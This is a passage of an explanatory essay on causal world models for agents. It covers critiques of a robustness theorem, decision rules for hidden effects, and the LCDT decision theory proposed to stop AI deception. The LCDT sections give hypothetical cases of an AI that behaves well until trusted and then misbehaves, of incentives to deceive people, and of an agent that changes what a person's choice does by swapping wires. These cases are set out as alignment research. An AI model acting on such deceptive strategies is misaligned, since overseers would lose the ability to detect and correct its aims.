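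Their first assumption also excludes the pump, because pumping affects yield by changing the soil. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions affect their environment. It also covers environments with several agents, and sequences of decisions in which an agent sees only part of the state.

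### Agents that are not told what has changed

A real agent usually has to work out what has changed. *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* objects that the theorem treats the agent as if it had a sense organ outside the world that detects every intervention directly.

Richens agrees that this is unnatural but replies that coping with an unknown change is strictly harder than coping with a known one. An agent that can do well without being told about the change could also do well when told, by ignoring the information, so the theorem applies to that agent too.

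The reply is correct, but it makes the theorem's condition harder to meet. If nobody tells the agent indoors what has happened to the pressure, it can't match the best policy for every change, however well it understands the weather. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to many real agents.

*An Illustrated Summary* also objects to the term "world model". The theorem shows that an observer could reconstruct a causal model from the agent's behaviour, not that the agent contains such a model and uses it to plan. The reconstructed model also depends on which variables the observer asks about. This may not matter for predicting what the agent will do, but it matters more if someone hopes to learn what the agent believes about its own effects by looking inside it.

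Later work has adopted the definition of an agent as something that returns a policy for each change. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls an agent "robustly capable" if its policy is optimal after every change. Suppose an agent has learned to answer questions about the wind from weather reports, and then somebody interferes with the wind measurement. A robustly capable agent would stop relying on that measurement and estimate the wind from the other measurements or from how often it is windy.

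### Allowing for effects of unknown size

An agent often has to act before it can run enough trials or learn enough structure, but it can still allow for a hidden effect without knowing its cause. Suppose that action A has a predicted gain of 2 and a possible hidden effect of up to 3 in either direction, while action B has a predicted gain of 1 and a possible hidden effect of up to 0.5.

| Action | Forecast | Worst case | Best case |
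|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| B | 1 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |

An agent that maximizes its worst-case gain chooses B, which gains at least 0.5. If hidden effects are as likely to help as to harm, B gains 1 less on average than A, whose average gain is still 2.

A different cautious rule is to limit how much the agent could miss by choosing the wrong action, which leads it to choose A. If the two hidden effects are unrelated, A could turn out at most 1.5 − (−1) = 2.5 worse than B, while B could turn out as much as 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 worse than A. B makes sense if any loss would be ruinous, as it might be for a farmer in debt. The case for A is stronger if the agent will face many such choices and cares only about the total.

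Both rules depend on the bounds. If the farmer had assumed that pumping could do at most 1 unit of hidden harm per unit of water, he would have expected a gain of at least 2 − 1 = 1 and still run the pump, even though the salt actually did 3 units of harm.

Some bounds come from physical limits. The farmer can't lose more than his whole crop, but a bound that wide may not help him choose between actions. A track record can give a narrower one. Suppose 50 past actions missed their forecasts by at most 0.5. If the next action is like a random draw from the same pool, the chance that it misses by more than any of them did is at most 1 in 51. A new well isn't such a draw, which is a reason to prefer actions with a precedent, as Johnston and colleagues also argued.

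Small actions are safer if hidden effects grow in proportion to the action. Pumping a tenth of a unit would change the farmer's yield by −0.1 instead of the expected +0.2, so he could discover the problem while the loss was still small. But small effects are harder to detect. If yields vary between fields with a standard deviation of 1 and he knows the average yield without pumping, he needs about 45 fields before a shortfall of 0.3 amounts to two standard errors. With a full unit of water, the shortfall of 3 would stand out in a single field.

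Small trials can also mislead if an effect has a threshold. The box in the Heating Up game destroys its prizes only above a certain temperature, so a short search at full speed might do no damage even if a longer one would.

An agent can undo a reversible action if it made a mistake, but it has to use the same incomplete model to predict which actions are reversible. A farmer can switch off an irrigation pump, but the salt stays in the soil. Similarly, people went on expecting high inflation after the government had lowered it.

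An agent can also decline to act, as Madapathi's planner did when every action looked unsafe. The planner used a single prediction for each action, with no margin for error, and Madapathi suggests that uncertainty estimates and conservative margins would help. But doing nothing also has a worst case, such as losing a crop to drought.

### Leaving out a route on purpose

The missing routes so far have all been mistakes or gaps in knowledge. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes leaving some out deliberately to stop AI systems from deceiving people, because an agent that believes it can't influence anyone has no reason to mislead them.

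LCDT stands for "lonely causal decision theory". An agent that follows it decides in four steps:

1. Take a causal model that marks which variables are agents' decisions.
2. On every path from the agent's current decision to another decision, including its own later ones, remove the last arrow.
3. Give each of those other decisions fixed probabilities, based on what the agent previously expected itself to do. These stay the same whichever action it now considers.
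4. Choose the action with the highest expected utility in the altered model.

Suppose an agent can gain 1 by misbehaving now, but its supervisor will see this and shut it down. If it behaves well, the supervisor will trust it with a job where it can gain 4 by misbehaving. Let the fixed probability that the supervisor trusts it be 0.5.

| What the agent does now | Full causal model | LCDT model |
|---|---|---|
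| Misbehaves | 1 | 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 |
| Behaves well | 4 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 |

An agent that uses the full model behaves well until it has the supervisor's trust. The LCDT agent misbehaves at once, because it assumes the supervisor's decision doesn't depend on its actions. This is a bad choice by its own standards, since it gets 1 when it could have had 4, but it helps its designers, who learn its aims while they can still correct them.

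The drawback is that the agent can't use its influence for good purposes either. It won't ask a person to open a door, since it expects the request to make no difference. The method also depends on marking the right variables. If the model represents a person as a collection of parts and marks none of them as an agent, the agent can still have an incentive to deceive that person.

The proposal's main use for LCDT is imitation. An agent that gains utility only by matching what a person would do needs to predict that person but does not need to influence them.

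### A burnt kite that somebody is still flying

In the comments on the proposal, Joe Collman objected that the altered model is incoherent. He imagined an LCDT agent that might burn someone's kite and previously expected to do so with 10% probability. The agent therefore gives the person a 90% chance of having a kite to steer, and this figure stays fixed even while it considers burning the kite. In its model, if it burns the kite, the kite no longer exists but the person is probably still flying it.

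Collman argued that almost any action with real consequences changes what somebody can do later. So an LCDT agent must either believe that its actions do nothing or accept contradictions like this one. Another commenter replied that the model would still produce an answer for every action, but agreed that the answer might be garbage.

Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the proposal, accepted the contradiction. The agent removes the arrows only when it makes a decision, so it can keep an accurate model for learning. Collman then pointed out that such an agent would do any amount of harm to other agents for a tiny gain, as long as the harm passed through their decisions. It might delete itself to free disk space, because it would assume that its future self would carry on as before. Hubinger answered that the agent would do this in training, where people could see the problem and fix it.

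That answer addresses deception but not usefulness, since designers would still have to find an LCDT agent that behaves well. Even imitation may be difficult, because the agent may need to run a simulation containing other agents to imitate a person accurately, and it would misjudge any adjustment whose effects passed through those agents. Hubinger agreed that this was a real concern.

LCDT also leaves open some routes around people's decisions. In another of Collman's examples, a person is about to press one of two buttons, and the agent swaps the wires behind them. The swap doesn't affect which button the person presses, so LCDT doesn't remove this route, even though the agent has changed what the person's choice does. The agent would gain nothing by hiding the swap, because it doesn't expect the person to react.

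The proposal also describes an agent that assumes other agents will do whatever gives it the least utility. In several test problems this agent is indifferent between its options because it expects the others to make all of them equally bad.

Unlike the farmer, an LCDT agent can't correct its mistakes through experience. After a bad harvest, the farmer can add an arrow to his model and use it the next season. An LCDT agent can learn exactly how people respond to it, but it removes the arrows representing those responses before its next decision.
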